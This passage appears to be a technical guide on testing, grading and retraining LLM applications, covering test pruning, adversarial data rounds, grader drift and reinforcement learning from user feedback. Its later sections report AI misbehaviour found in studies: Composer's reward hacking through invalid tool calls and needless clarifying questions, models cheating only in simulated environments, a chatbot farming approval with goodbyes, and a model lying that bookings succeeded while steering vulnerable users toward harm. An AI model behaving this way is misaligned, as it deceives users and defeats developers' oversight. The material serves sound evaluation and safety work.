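Test sets built this way keep growing. Moving mastered tasks into the regression suite, as Anthropic advises, keeps the capability tests difficult but makes the regression suite longer. One of Lee and Kahng's participants wanted to hide cases whose results never changed. That is harmless if the tool still runs them, but deleting them is riskier. Regression tests are supposed to pass almost every time, so an unchanging result doesn't mean a test is useless.

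A case is redundant if another case would catch the same faults. The team can look for this in its records of earlier versions:

| Test case | Version 3 | Version 5 | Version 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score during a job search | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Credit score during a house move | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| An ex-wife's credit score | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| A request to write a CV | Pass | Pass | Fail |
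| A question about a lost card | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The job search and house move cases test the same rule and failed on the same version, so the team could probably drop one. But one shared failure could be a coincidence, especially as a model's answers vary, so the team should first run both cases several times on more than one faulty version. The lost card case has never failed, but it should stay because it is the only test of its subject.

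For a large suite, software can suggest which tests to delete. *Large Language Models for Unit Testing* (2025), a review of research on testing small pieces of code, describes a method that turns each test into a list of numbers representing its content, measures how similar the tests are, and picks the best subset that fits the available time. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) recommends grouping prompts by meaning to check that the tests cover many kinds of request. But similarity alone is a poor reason to delete a test. The questions about a customer's own credit score and an ex-husband's are nearly identical, but the suite needs both because they have opposite answers.

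Generated tests overlap a lot. *MIST-RL* (2026) had a model write 20 tests for each programming problem in a set. A quarter of the tests, usually the first five, accounted for more than 85% of the suite's ability to detect planted faults. About 60% of the checks in the later tests were on parts of the program that earlier tests had already covered.

*HARDTESTGEN* (2025) measures redundancy by deleting tests at random and checking how much worse the suite becomes. For 500 programming problems, it measured the share of passing programs that were actually correct. Removing 60% of the official tests lowered this share by only 0.63%, while removing 60% of a leaner suite lowered it by 5.94%. A team with a chatbot could do something similar by keeping a few old versions with known faults and checking how many a smaller suite still catches.

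Some redundancy is worth keeping, because several similar cases give a more reliable result than one. *CASPER* (2026) looks for regressions in groups of related cases, which it calls slices. If eight out of ten questions about credit scores start to fail, the team knows where to look, whereas one failed case may be chance and a drop in the total score doesn't show what broke. The team can choose the number of cases in each slice based on how much a failure would matter.

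*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* recommends running a compact set of test cases after every change, covering the product's main uses and past failures. The team can run other cases only before a release, which keeps them in use while avoiding most of their cost.

### Searching for failures in rounds

Once a model passes most of its tests, the team needs harder ones. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo et al., 2021) describes a website that collects them in rounds. People try to write inputs that the current model gets wrong but another person would get right. Other people check the successful attempts, and developers use the results to train and test a stronger model for the next round.

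Dynabench began with four tasks, including answering questions about a passage and detecting hate speech. Depending on the task, between 33% and 44% of the examples people wrote fooled the model and passed the check. These figures measure how often people fool a model when they are trying to, which will usually be much more often than ordinary users encounter a failure.

As the model improves, each new failure costs more to find. In the later rounds of one project that Dynabench continued, paid workers fooled the model less than one time in ten. Its examples cost about $1.00 each to collect and check, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 each in ordinary datasets of the same kind. Kiela and colleagues argue that the extra cost may be worth it if the harder tests stay useful for longer.

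Examples written to make a model fail can also be unusual. One question-answering model got worse at ordinary questions when trained only on such examples, but not when trained on both kinds. If people write examples against a single model, they may find only that model's quirks, so Kiela and colleagues suggest having them write examples that several different models get wrong.

*ArenaBencher* (2025) applies this idea without human writers, using feedback from several models to update existing benchmarks. After it updated GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of the small model Qwen3-4B fell by 35.7%. Most models' accuracy fell further when the update used feedback from three models instead of one. The models had not changed, so the lower scores show only that the new questions were harder.

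### Why progress can stall after three rounds

Collecting failures in rounds is not guaranteed to keep improving a model. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) studies an idealised version in which models sort examples into two classes and every example has a correct label that some model could learn. In each round, developers train a model whose error on the current data is at most $\varepsilon$. People then find *all* the examples it gets wrong, and the next model trains on a mixture of the starting data and the failures of every earlier model. At the end, the models vote on each answer.

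If training were perfect, three rounds would be enough for a majority vote to always be correct. Each model would get every earlier failure right, so no two models would share a mistake, and the other two would outvote the one that was wrong.

With imperfect training, the vote fails only where at least two of the three models are wrong. Assume that the starting data is representative and that each mixture has equal parts. The second model's data is half starting data and half failures of the first model. Since its total error is at most $\varepsilon$, it can get at most $2\varepsilon$ of those failures wrong. The failures themselves make up at most $\varepsilon$ of all examples, so the two models share mistakes on at most $2\varepsilon^2$ of them. The same reasoning gives $3\varepsilon^2$ for the first and third models and $6\varepsilon^2$ for the second and third. Adding these up gives

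$$\text{error of the vote}\le 11\varepsilon^2$$

If each model has an error of 1% on its own data, the vote is wrong at most 0.11% of the time.

The limit depends on how closely the starting data matches what users ask. Any difference adds a second term, proportional to $\varepsilon$ times the size of the difference. When the difference is large, as it is for a team that starts from complaints alone, the limit is on the order of $\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon^2$.

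Further rounds may not help, because the models can start repeating errors that earlier rounds corrected. Each new set of failures makes the older ones a smaller share of the training data. If the data has 20 equal parts, a model can get one part entirely wrong and still have an error of only 5%. Shirali and colleagues prove that, for any number of rounds and any way of weighting the data or the votes, there are cases in which the error stays at or above $\varepsilon^2/8$.

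This result describes the worst case, and it leaves some room for improvement, since at $\varepsilon$ = 1% the floor is about 0.001%, far below the 0.11% that three rounds guarantee. To see whether stalling happens in practice, Shirali and colleagues simulated the process 100 times on small photographs and 50 times on pairs of sentences. They kept only examples that an existing model had classified correctly, so a perfect score was possible. The average error never reached zero, and with the photographs, runs that started badly tended to stay bad.

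The $11\varepsilon^2$ limit applies only when all the models vote, but product teams usually release just the newest one. They also find only some of the failures, fewer than the theory assumes. Kiela and colleagues recommend testing each new model on every earlier round as well as on good fixed tests. The team should report each round separately, because a model that no longer passes any tests from one of 20 rounds can still score 95% overall.

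Wrong or disputed labels make matters worse because they become concentrated among the failures. Suppose that 5% of the examples have random labels and the model makes genuine mistakes on another 1%. No model can predict a random label, so it will get about half of them wrong, or 2.5% of all examples. More than 70% of the "failures" will then be bad labels. If these failures make up half of the next training set, the share of randomly labelled examples in it rises from 5% to about 38%. Shirali and colleagues prove that this concentration occurs whenever the share of random labels is larger than the model's training error, and that it can last for many rounds. Having a second person check each failure, as Dynabench does, removes careless mistakes, but not questions on which reasonable people disagree.

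A more complicated design can do better. Shirali and colleagues run three rounds and combine the three resulting models by a vote. People look for failures of this combined model, and those failures go into the data for another three rounds. The process then repeats once more, giving three combined models, which vote on the final answer. With representative starting data, the error falls to the order of $\varepsilon^3$, though no further in the worst case.

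This takes nine rounds of collection instead of three, and the rounds have to happen one after another because separate teams working at the same time might find the same failures. Adding another layer would take 27 rounds, while no real project that Shirali and colleagues knew of had gone beyond 20. The finished system would also have to run nine models for every answer. Nine models can vote on whether a comment is hateful, but it is much less clear how they would vote on a paragraph of financial advice.

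## Revising the pass criteria and the graders

Every test case needs a criterion for passing, but reviewers often can't state one until they have read some answers. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports this problem in a study of nine practitioners and names it criteria drift. The practitioners needed criteria to grade answers, but kept changing them as they graded. A team that uses such criteria to approve releases needs to know whether a new standard is better than the old one or just closer to what the model already does.

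### How EvalGen works

EvalGen, the tool the practitioners were trying out, helps a developer write automatic checks for a prompt's outputs. GPT-4 reads the prompt and suggests criteria, such as a word limit, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, either as short Python functions or as instructions for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, the developer reads outputs and marks each one good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that agrees best with those marks.

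EvalGen uses one mark for the whole output. It treats an output marked good as meeting every criterion, but a bad mark doesn't show which criterion the output failed. A length check could therefore look accurate only because the long answers happened to be bad for other reasons. Four of the nine practitioners asked to grade each criterion separately.

The practitioners had all built products with language models, and each had up to 40 minutes. In the standard task, GPT-3.5 Turbo picked out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. Most practitioners started from suggested criteria, and only two graded some outputs first. While grading, one of them found rules that were missing from the prompt. Another practitioner, who hadn't graded any outputs first, said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria.

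At the end, the practitioners rated how well the checks matched their grades, on a scale from 1 to 7. The ratings ranged from 1 to 6 and averaged 3.8. Shankar and colleagues attribute the low ratings mainly to the practitioners' uncertainty about their own criteria.

### Better standards or looser ones?

Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and they also reinterpreted existing ones. Two of these reinterpretations went in opposite directions.

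The model was prompted not to extract hashtags. Some outputs dropped the hashtag symbol but kept the name, turning "#Nike" into "Nike". One practitioner thought this was fine, and another thought that nothing from a hashtag should appear at all. EvalGen gave both the same check, which tested for the symbol and so suited only the first. One practitioner said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it," and the ambiguity in this prompt would probably have been hard to notice before the outputs exposed it.

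Two practitioners also had a rule that all extracted items must be proper nouns. Both wanted to change "all" to "most" after seeing that many outputs broke the rule. They may have reasonably decided that one stray common noun does little harm, but they got the idea from the model's mistakes. Nothing in the standard prompt supports "most", since it describes the task as named entity recognition, which means finding names.

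Shankar and colleagues argue that more time would not have settled the criteria, because people adapt them to the outputs they see, much as teachers revise a marking scheme while reading essays. This is good evidence that criteria depend on outputs but weak evidence that they improve, since people who were lowering their standards would behave in the same way. To distinguish improving standards from slipping ones, researchers could have two groups read outputs from different models and then grade the same mixed set. If each group favoured the habits of the model it had read, its standards would have shifted to fit that model's outputs.

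Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, came closer to measuring such shifts. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate AI-generated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Between rounds, they tuned the system that selected the ideas to match the researchers' first ratings. The second batch scored 0.29 points higher on a ten-point scale, but the rating of a human-written idea that appeared in both rounds rose by 0.44 points. After Zhang and colleagues subtracted each researcher's shift, the second batch no longer showed an improvement.

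The 0.44-point rise could be chance (p = 0.12), so the researchers may not have become more lenient. A change of less than about 4.4 points in one person's score could be noise. Still, without the repeated idea, the team would probably have reported a gain. Zhang and colleagues recommend including repeated items in every round of rating.

Practice doesn't reliably make graders more accurate either. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes people who assessed chatbot answers over several rounds. In the first two rounds, they grew familiar with the criteria but didn't necessarily judge better, and they sometimes valued length and apparent effort over accuracy.

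Some revisions do help. In *RubricCraft*, Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had models write rubrics for spreadsheet tasks and revise them after seeing attempts. In their example, a user asks for a column of totals. One attempt uses formulas and another pastes in fixed numbers. Both show the right totals, but only the formulas will update when the data changes. A rubric written before anyone saw the attempts may not mention this difference.

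AI reviewers audited 19 rubric revisions that drew on attempts by three different models, and judged 11 to be improvements, four harmful and four neutral. The harm included accepting a mistake that all three models had made. Using attempts from different models seems to help, because rubrics revised this way covered more of the fixes that the benchmark required (49%, up from 39%), while rubrics revised after a single attempt covered no more than before. But 19 revisions is a small sample, and the reviewers were AI agents.

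### Criteria drawn from the outputs

Attune, a more recent tool described in *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026), takes its criteria directly from the texts it scores. A language model compares pairs of texts and gives reasons for preferring one. The tool turns these reasons into criteria, assigns scores that contradict as few of the comparisons as possible, and describes each score with rules that the user can edit.

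Eight experts in health care, law, education and AI evaluation tried Attune. They checked their criteria once, at the start, and rarely went back to them, whereas EvalGen's users kept revising theirs. The criteria Attune derived may have been good, but the experts may also have been too easily convinced. Some added their own criterion, saw that none of the texts met it, and took this as a sign that Attune's list was complete. It could equally mean that every text had the same gap. For example, if none of a bank's chatbot replies mentions a fee, comparing the replies will never produce a criterion about fees. Chopra and colleagues acknowledge that Attune can find only qualities that appear in the texts.

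The experts also built validation sets of only three to eight texts each. With five texts, changing one verdict moves the accuracy by 20 percentage points.

The accuracy figures show how much a written standard from outside can add:

| Share of scores that matched the experts' | Attune's own criteria | With the dataset's written rules |
|---|---|---|
| 86 simulated emergency patients | 60% | 86% |
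| 500 student essays | 18% | 58% |
| 500 product search results | 56% | 62% |

The researchers translated the written rules into Attune's criteria by hand, so a typical user might gain less. Ordinary scoring prompts improved too, from 36% to 78% on the patients.

Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) survey rubrics in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* and distinguish criteria based on the task, on outside knowledge such as professional standards, and on the behaviour of models. They note that criteria based on behaviour need outside verification to be valid. A team revising its tests can use model outputs to find issues the criteria should address, but it has to rely on the specification or an expert to decide what counts as correct.

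### How well a check agrees with people

Once the team has settled a criterion, it needs to know whether the automatic check applies it as people would. Shankar and colleagues use two measures:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{bad outputs that the check fails}}{\text{all bad outputs}}$$

$$\text{false failure rate}=\frac{\text{good outputs that the check fails}}{\text{all good outputs}}$$

Suppose people grade 50 outputs and the check gives these results:

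| | People say bad | People say good |
|---|---|---|
| Check fails it | 8 | 4 |
| Check passes it | 2 | 36 |

Coverage is 8 out of 10, or 80%, and the false failure rate is 4 out of 40, or 10%. The check agrees with people on 44 of the 50 outputs, or 88%. A check that passed everything would still agree with people on 80% of the outputs, but its coverage would be zero, so the team should report both coverage and the false failure rate.

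Ten bad outputs are too few to estimate coverage precisely, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%. The true false failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 23%. The team needs more bad outputs to narrow the range for coverage, and complaints are a quick way to find them.

A low false failure rate can still produce many false alarms when bad outputs are rare. If 20 of 1,000 outputs are bad, a check might catch 16 of them but also fail 98 of the 980 good ones. About six out of seven alarms would then be false.

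The two measures also let the team correct a failure rate. If $r$ is the share of outputs that the check fails, $c$ its coverage and $f$ its false failure rate, the true share of bad outputs is

$$b=\frac{r-f}{c-f}$$

In the example, the check fails 12 of the 50 outputs, or 24%, and the formula gives (0.24 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10), which is the correct 20%. If the check fails 17% of the next version's outputs, the estimate is 10%. This estimate assumes the check works equally well on both versions. If the new version makes subtler mistakes, coverage will fall and the estimate will be too low, so people should grade some of the new outputs as well.

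Using several checks together catches more bad outputs but also rejects more good ones, because an output fails if it fails any check. Four independent checks that each wrongly fail 10% of good outputs will together fail 34% of them. On 100 product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 36 of the 49 bad ones but also rejected 20 of the 51 good ones. An earlier, fully automatic tool used nine checks and rejected about as many good descriptions, but caught only 24 bad ones. On medical notes, EvalGen caught only 9 of the 27 bad outputs. These checks could help a developer find problems, but they would make a poor acceptance test.

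Developers should check LLM judges against human grades or facts about the task, rather than against other LLM judges. Judges can share a preference for fluent answers over accurate ones, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that layers of models checking models can amplify that preference.

### Recalibrating a judge after a rubric changes

Changing the rubric makes the old agreement figures out of date, even if the judge doesn't change. Suppose the team relaxes a rule and four of the ten bad outputs now count as good, leaving six bad outputs and 44 good ones. The judge still fails the same 12 outputs. Of the eight it was right to fail under the old rule, five are still bad and three are now good. Coverage is now 5 out of 6, or 83%, and the false failure rate is 7 out of 44, or 16%.

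Overall agreement drops only from 88% to 84%, which is easy to overlook, but the judge misjudges three of the four outputs that the new rule was meant to affect. The team should therefore look separately at outputs whose correct verdict has changed.

Rewriting a rubric doesn't guarantee that the judge will follow it. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested a judge by reversing its criteria. They took 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a set of health questions with criteria written by clinicians, and used answers from two small models, Gemma and LLaMA. Mistral-7B rewrote each criterion to mean the opposite, and the researchers inspected the rewrites. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, graded each answer under both the original and the reversed criteria.

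| Verdicts under the two versions | Gemma's answers | LLaMA's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed, as expected | 168 (16.8%) | 322 (32.2%) |
| "Violated" both times | 824 | 646 |
| "Satisfied" both times | 8 | 31 |

Nearly all the unchanged verdicts were "violated", and some may have been right. If one criterion requires the correct dose of a drug and its reversal requires a wrong dose, an answer that gives no dose fails both. The low percentages therefore probably overstate how often the judge ignored the wording.

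A companion test avoids this problem by keeping the criterion and changing the answer. Mistral-7B wrote one answer to meet each criterion and another to break it. The judge told the two apart in only 186 of 493 pairs (37.7%). It gave both answers the same verdict in 219 pairs and reversed them in 88. Some of Mistral's answers may not have met or broken the criterion as intended, but the result is still poor. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, is a small model from 2024, and today's leading models would probably do much better. A team can easily repeat both tests with its own judge.

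To recalibrate the judge, people first regrade a sample of outputs under the new rubric without seeing the judge's verdicts. The team uses part of the sample to adjust the judge's instructions and the rest to measure coverage and the false failure rate. Without this split, the team may fit the instructions to a handful of examples. Anthropic recommends using a separate judge for each quality in the rubric and letting it answer "Unknown" when it lacks information. Once the judge agrees closely with experts, occasional human checks are enough. A judge that developers train together with the model needs closer watching, since it can change with every update.

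The team also has to regrade the outputs of older versions. Under the original rule, 40 of the old version's 50 outputs passed, a score of 80%. The same outputs score 88% under the relaxed rule. If the new version scores 84% under the relaxed rule, it is four points worse than the old version, but it would appear four points better if the team compared it with the original 80%.

A change in the judge can cause the same confusion even when the rubric stays the same. *Who Drifted* (2026) tested how to separate changes in a judge from changes in the system it grades. It rescored the same outputs using a smaller model, or the same model with harsher instructions, including "when torn between two adjacent scores always choose the lower." Because the outputs were identical, any shift in the scores had to come from the judge. A team should therefore save its outputs and record which judge model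 and instructions produced each score.

### When the test is wrong

Sometimes a test needs to change, even though the change will raise the model's score. Claude Opus 4.5's rise from 42% to 95% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research, came partly from fixes to the test. The grader had required too many decimal places, some task descriptions were ambiguous, and other tasks had random results that nobody could reproduce exactly. These fixes are easy to defend because they correct faults that exist no matter which model takes the test.

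The 53-point rise is harder to interpret because the 95% score also relied on less restrictive software around the model, and Anthropic doesn't say how much each change contributed. Regrading the original attempts with the repaired grader would isolate the effect of the looser number matching, but the rewritten tasks would need new attempts.

OpenAI's audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems found similar faults on a larger scale. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution didn't need. In another 18.8%, they were too wide and checked for things that the description didn't mention. For example, one description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a code change that had fixed three. Models often fixed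 the described bug but failed the tests because of the other two.

The remaining 5.1% had other faults. In total, about 82 problems were faulty, or 16% of the full benchmark. Three experts had reviewed every problem before the benchmark's release, so careful screening at the start was not enough. The audit looked only at problems that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, so it would have missed most tests that were too lenient.

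Unfair tests can also reward a model for the wrong reasons. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. A model that had never seen those notes could have written an equally good fix and failed.

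Reference answers need the same scrutiny. In the audit of spreadsheet rubrics, Hasanbeig and colleagues report that the benchmark's reference answer was wrong in 11 of the 19 cases where models' attempts had cast doubt on the rubric. The rate for ordinary tasks is likely to be much lower, because these cases were already in doubt. Even so, someone should check the test when several different models' answers conflict with it in the same way.

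### A procedure for changing a criterion

Anthropic says a team should revise a test if the grading is unfair, the task is ambiguous, the grader rejects valid solutions or the surrounding software limits the model. A reviewer can check for these problems without knowing how the revision would affect the score. The following procedure combines that advice with precautions drawn from the studies of graders.

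1. **Give a reason from the specification.** The person proposing the change quotes the passage that supports it, and writes one example that should now pass and one that should still fail. Changing "all" to "most" in the proper noun rule would stop here, because the prompt offers no support for it. If the specification is silent or ambiguous, as with the hashtags, its owner settles the rule before anyone edits the test.

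2. **Collect a varied set of outputs.** These should come from several versions of the model and, if possible, from other companies' models. They should include outputs that currently pass as well as failures.

3. **Hide where the outputs came from.** Someone removes model names, dates and earlier scores, and shuffles the outputs. Two reviewers who did not propose the change then grade them separately. Reviewers may still recognise a model's style, which is another reason to include several models. The set should also contain a few outputs that the same reviewers graded months ago under a criterion that has not changed. If those grades have moved, the reviewers' standards have shifted too.

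4. **Recalibrate the grader.** The team measures coverage and the false failure rate on outputs that it did not use to adjust the grader. It checks separately that the verdict changes where it should and stays the same where it should not.

5. **Regrade every version that the team still compares.** Saved outputs are enough unless the task itself has changed. The team reports scores under both the old and new criteria.

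The team should finish all this, including getting approval from whoever has authority over the tests, before it scores the next release candidate. Once people know that a candidate has failed by two points, they will find it much harder to judge fairly whether the criterion it missed was too strict.

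## Updating the model from user feedback

Once a team knows what went wrong and has tests that can detect it, the team can edit the prompt or change the model's weights through supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation or reinforcement learning. Preference optimisation trains the model directly on people's judgments of its answers, making the answers they liked more likely and those they disliked less likely.

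| Method | What the team needs | Speed | How to undo it | Typical side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the prompt | A clear description of the right behaviour | Minutes, plus testing | Restore the old text | The instruction also changes answers to other requests |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Examples of good answers | Minutes for a tiny model, much longer for a large one | Restore the old weights | The model gets worse at things the examples don't cover |
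| Preference optimisation | Pairs of better and worse answers, or single answers marked good or bad | Similar to fine-tuning | Restore the old weights | The model copies superficial features of popular answers, such as length or emojis |
| Reinforcement learning | A way to score new answers, or a steady supply of user reactions | Hours to days per round | Restore the old weights and repair the reward | The model finds ways to score well without doing the task |

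A prompt is usually the best place to start, because one complaint can be enough to write a new line and anyone can delete the line later. But some behaviour is hard to put into words. Cursor makes a code editor with AI agents. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, its research lead Federico Cassano says that some of the agent's tools are difficult to describe briefly, so the company trains the model to use them instead of describing them in the prompt.

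Fine-tuning works well when people can write down the right answer. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The model often replied in English to people writing in Hindi. The team built fine-tuning and preference data from these failures, and on a hard test set the share of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%.

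The usual method of preference optimisation, DPO, uses comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. Most users see only one answer, so trained annotators make the comparisons at Meta. Meta uses DPO to make small fixes for urgent safety and style problems. A related method, KTO, needs only a good or bad rating of a single answer, which users can give with a thumbs button.

Reinforcement learning takes the most work. To train a model on the hearts that users gave its messages, Han and colleagues first trained a reward model on a million examples. Each round of training then took one to two days on 256 Nvidia H100 chips. With this method, the model can find good answers that nobody wrote down, but it can also exploit unforeseen loopholes in the reward.

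Restoring old weights is quick if the team saved them, but it removes the whole update. If an update used 500 complaints and three of them made the model's behavior harmful, the team has to retrain the model without those three to keep the rest of the update.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explained how Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on live use. SpaceX has since bought Cursor, and according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026), the product became Grok Build on 30 November. The loop has five steps:

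1. The editor records how users respond to the current version of the model.
2. Cursor turns these responses into rewards.
3. It calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and applies the changes.
4. It runs its test suites, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. Speed matters because the training method estimates how to improve a model from that model's own actions. Once the weights change, the recorded actions come from an older model, and the estimate becomes less reliable. Meta found a similar benefit from fresh data. Nie and colleagues trained two copies of a model, one on prompts from the latest version's conversations and the other on prompts from earlier versions' conversations. In a live test, people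 who used the first copy engaged with it 10.6% more.

Cassano declined to say how Composer's reward works, but Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simple example for Tab, Cursor's autocomplete model. Suppose Tab should suggest code only when the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

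$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 25%. The real reward is more complicated. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer unwanted ones to ignore.

For Composer, Cursor reports these results from an A/B test, which gives different versions to randomly chosen users:

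| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

These are Cursor's own figures, reported without sample sizes, starting rates or margins of error. If they are relative changes and 20% of follow-ups expressed dissatisfaction before, that share would have fallen to 19.4%. The first two measures also probably resemble the reward, since Cursor trains on edits and user responses. Gains on these two measures show that training moved the model in the intended direction, but they are weaker evidence that the code got better.

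Live training also has practical limits. In a simulation, a model can try the same task 16 or 128 times, so it is clear which attempts work best. With a real user, it gets only one attempt, and a bad one wastes the user's time, so the model has to be good before live training starts. Composer's biggest gains came from this earlier training. Cursor built Composer 2 by training an open model, Kimi K2.5, on large amounts of code and then on simulated tasks. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives CursorBench scores of 44.2% for Composer 1.5 and 61.3% for Composer 2.

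### Two reward failures

Composer calls tools to do things like read a file or run a command. At first, Cursor discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts never received a negative reward. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they discovered this. They fixed it by keeping the examples with invalid calls and counting them as bad examples.

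In the second failure, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Some of the questions were useful, but nothing in the reward discouraged it from asking more, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through its monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilised the editing rate.

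Under Tab's simpler reward, doing nothing can score higher than attempting an edit. An edit with a 10% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.15, while a question scores 0. This is the right incentive for autocomplete, because nobody asked for a suggestion. But a Composer user has asked for a change, so avoiding every difficult edit makes the product useless. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, an edit would score better than a question when its chance of success was above 20%, rather than 25%. A penalty of 0.25 would favor any edit with some chance of success, even when the request is unclear. Cursor doesn't say how it balanced edits against questions.

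### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking (earning a high reward without doing what the developers wanted). But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training, because real users want their work done and will object, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score.

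There is some evidence for this. Cassano says models sometimes recognise a simulated environment and use tricks there that they don't use with real users. In a later post about Composer 2.5, Cursor reports that creating large numbers of artificial tasks also led to unexpected reward hacking.

But the argument holds only if the reward captures what users want, and in both of Composer's failures it didn't. A broken tool call may well have annoyed the user, but Cursor had discarded that example. Staff noticed the excessive questions by watching the editing rate. User complaints can expose cheating only if they affect the reward or reach someone looking for problems.

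Meta's version 12 is better evidence for Cursor's claim. Meta used one reward model based on user conversations and another based on internal ones. The user-based model rated version 12's answers higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, which is unusually high, but the internal one did so only 43.7% of the time. In a live test, active users' engagement with the characters fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had trained version 12 too hard against an unreliable reward. They now treat a win rate above 65%, or a large gap between the two reward models, as a warning. They also found reactions such as thumbs-up too noisy to train on directly, so they used them only to help select fine-tuning examples.

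Meta's experiment with hearts suggests the opposite. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how heavily the reward weighted hearts, and tested each on at least a million real prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

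Users often give hearts at the end of a chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly. Hearts are so rare that the 28% increase amounts to only 280 more per million messages, while replies containing "bye" rose by about 20,000 per million. The hearts came from real users, and any they withheld because of the extra goodbyes did not cancel the gain.

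A standard check would have supported this reward. Across ten earlier models that Meta hadn't trained on hearts, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts. But the reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness.

Users may even thank a model for a failure they cannot see. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small customer-service agents on how simulated customers ended their conversations. The customers could not see the database that recorded whether the agent had completed their request. A program interpreted their reactions correctly, but in 80% of the conversations it selected for training, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it. After 30 days, the larger agent's success rate had dropped from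 23% to 4%.

Cursor's claim is therefore plausible for failures that a programmer can see, such as code that doesn't run, but much weaker for hidden security flaws. Meta caught version 12 because the live test measured something separate from the reward, and other teams need a similar check.

### Training for approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when some users approve of harmful answers. They used KTO to repeatedly train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The conversations covered personal problems, bookings, risky decisions and politics.

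Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the model told the user that the booking had succeeded. When users described an urge to take drugs or steal, it encouraged them. Larger models, including a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, showed the same pattern.

In that experiment, every user rewarded bad answers. Williams and colleagues then changed the personal-problem conversations so that only 2% of users rewarded them, and gave those users background details suggesting they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in this group and gave the other 98% appropriate advice. This earned approval from both groups, whereas encouraging everyone would have lost the approval of most users. The model still treated the groups differently when the background no longer said that the 2% were gullible.

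The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety data had little effect on the harmful advice, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data reduced some of the damage. In the booking task, this stopped the model from lying, but the model began to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. Scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language often did not change, and they did not change at all when only 2% of users were susceptible. Adding safety data improved the scores, but the model kept giving harmful advice.

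Williams and colleagues used simulated users and admit that the conversations about risky decisions were unrealistic, so we can't infer from the experiment how often real people would reward such answers or how a current leading model would respond. The experiment still shows why a team should examine the groups and situations that supplied the training feedback, since an average over all users can miss a problem that affects 2% of them.

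Milder flattery needs no gullible users. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one agrees with the user and reviewers choose it 55% of the time. In the usual model of preferences, this gives the agreeable answer a reward advantage of $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the old model changes the odds of giving that answer as follows:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times e^{0.2/\beta}$$

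Here $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If the old model gave each answer half the time, a slight preference for the agreeable answer in the data will make the new model give that answer 88% of the time when $\beta$ is 0.1, and 98% when it is 0.05.

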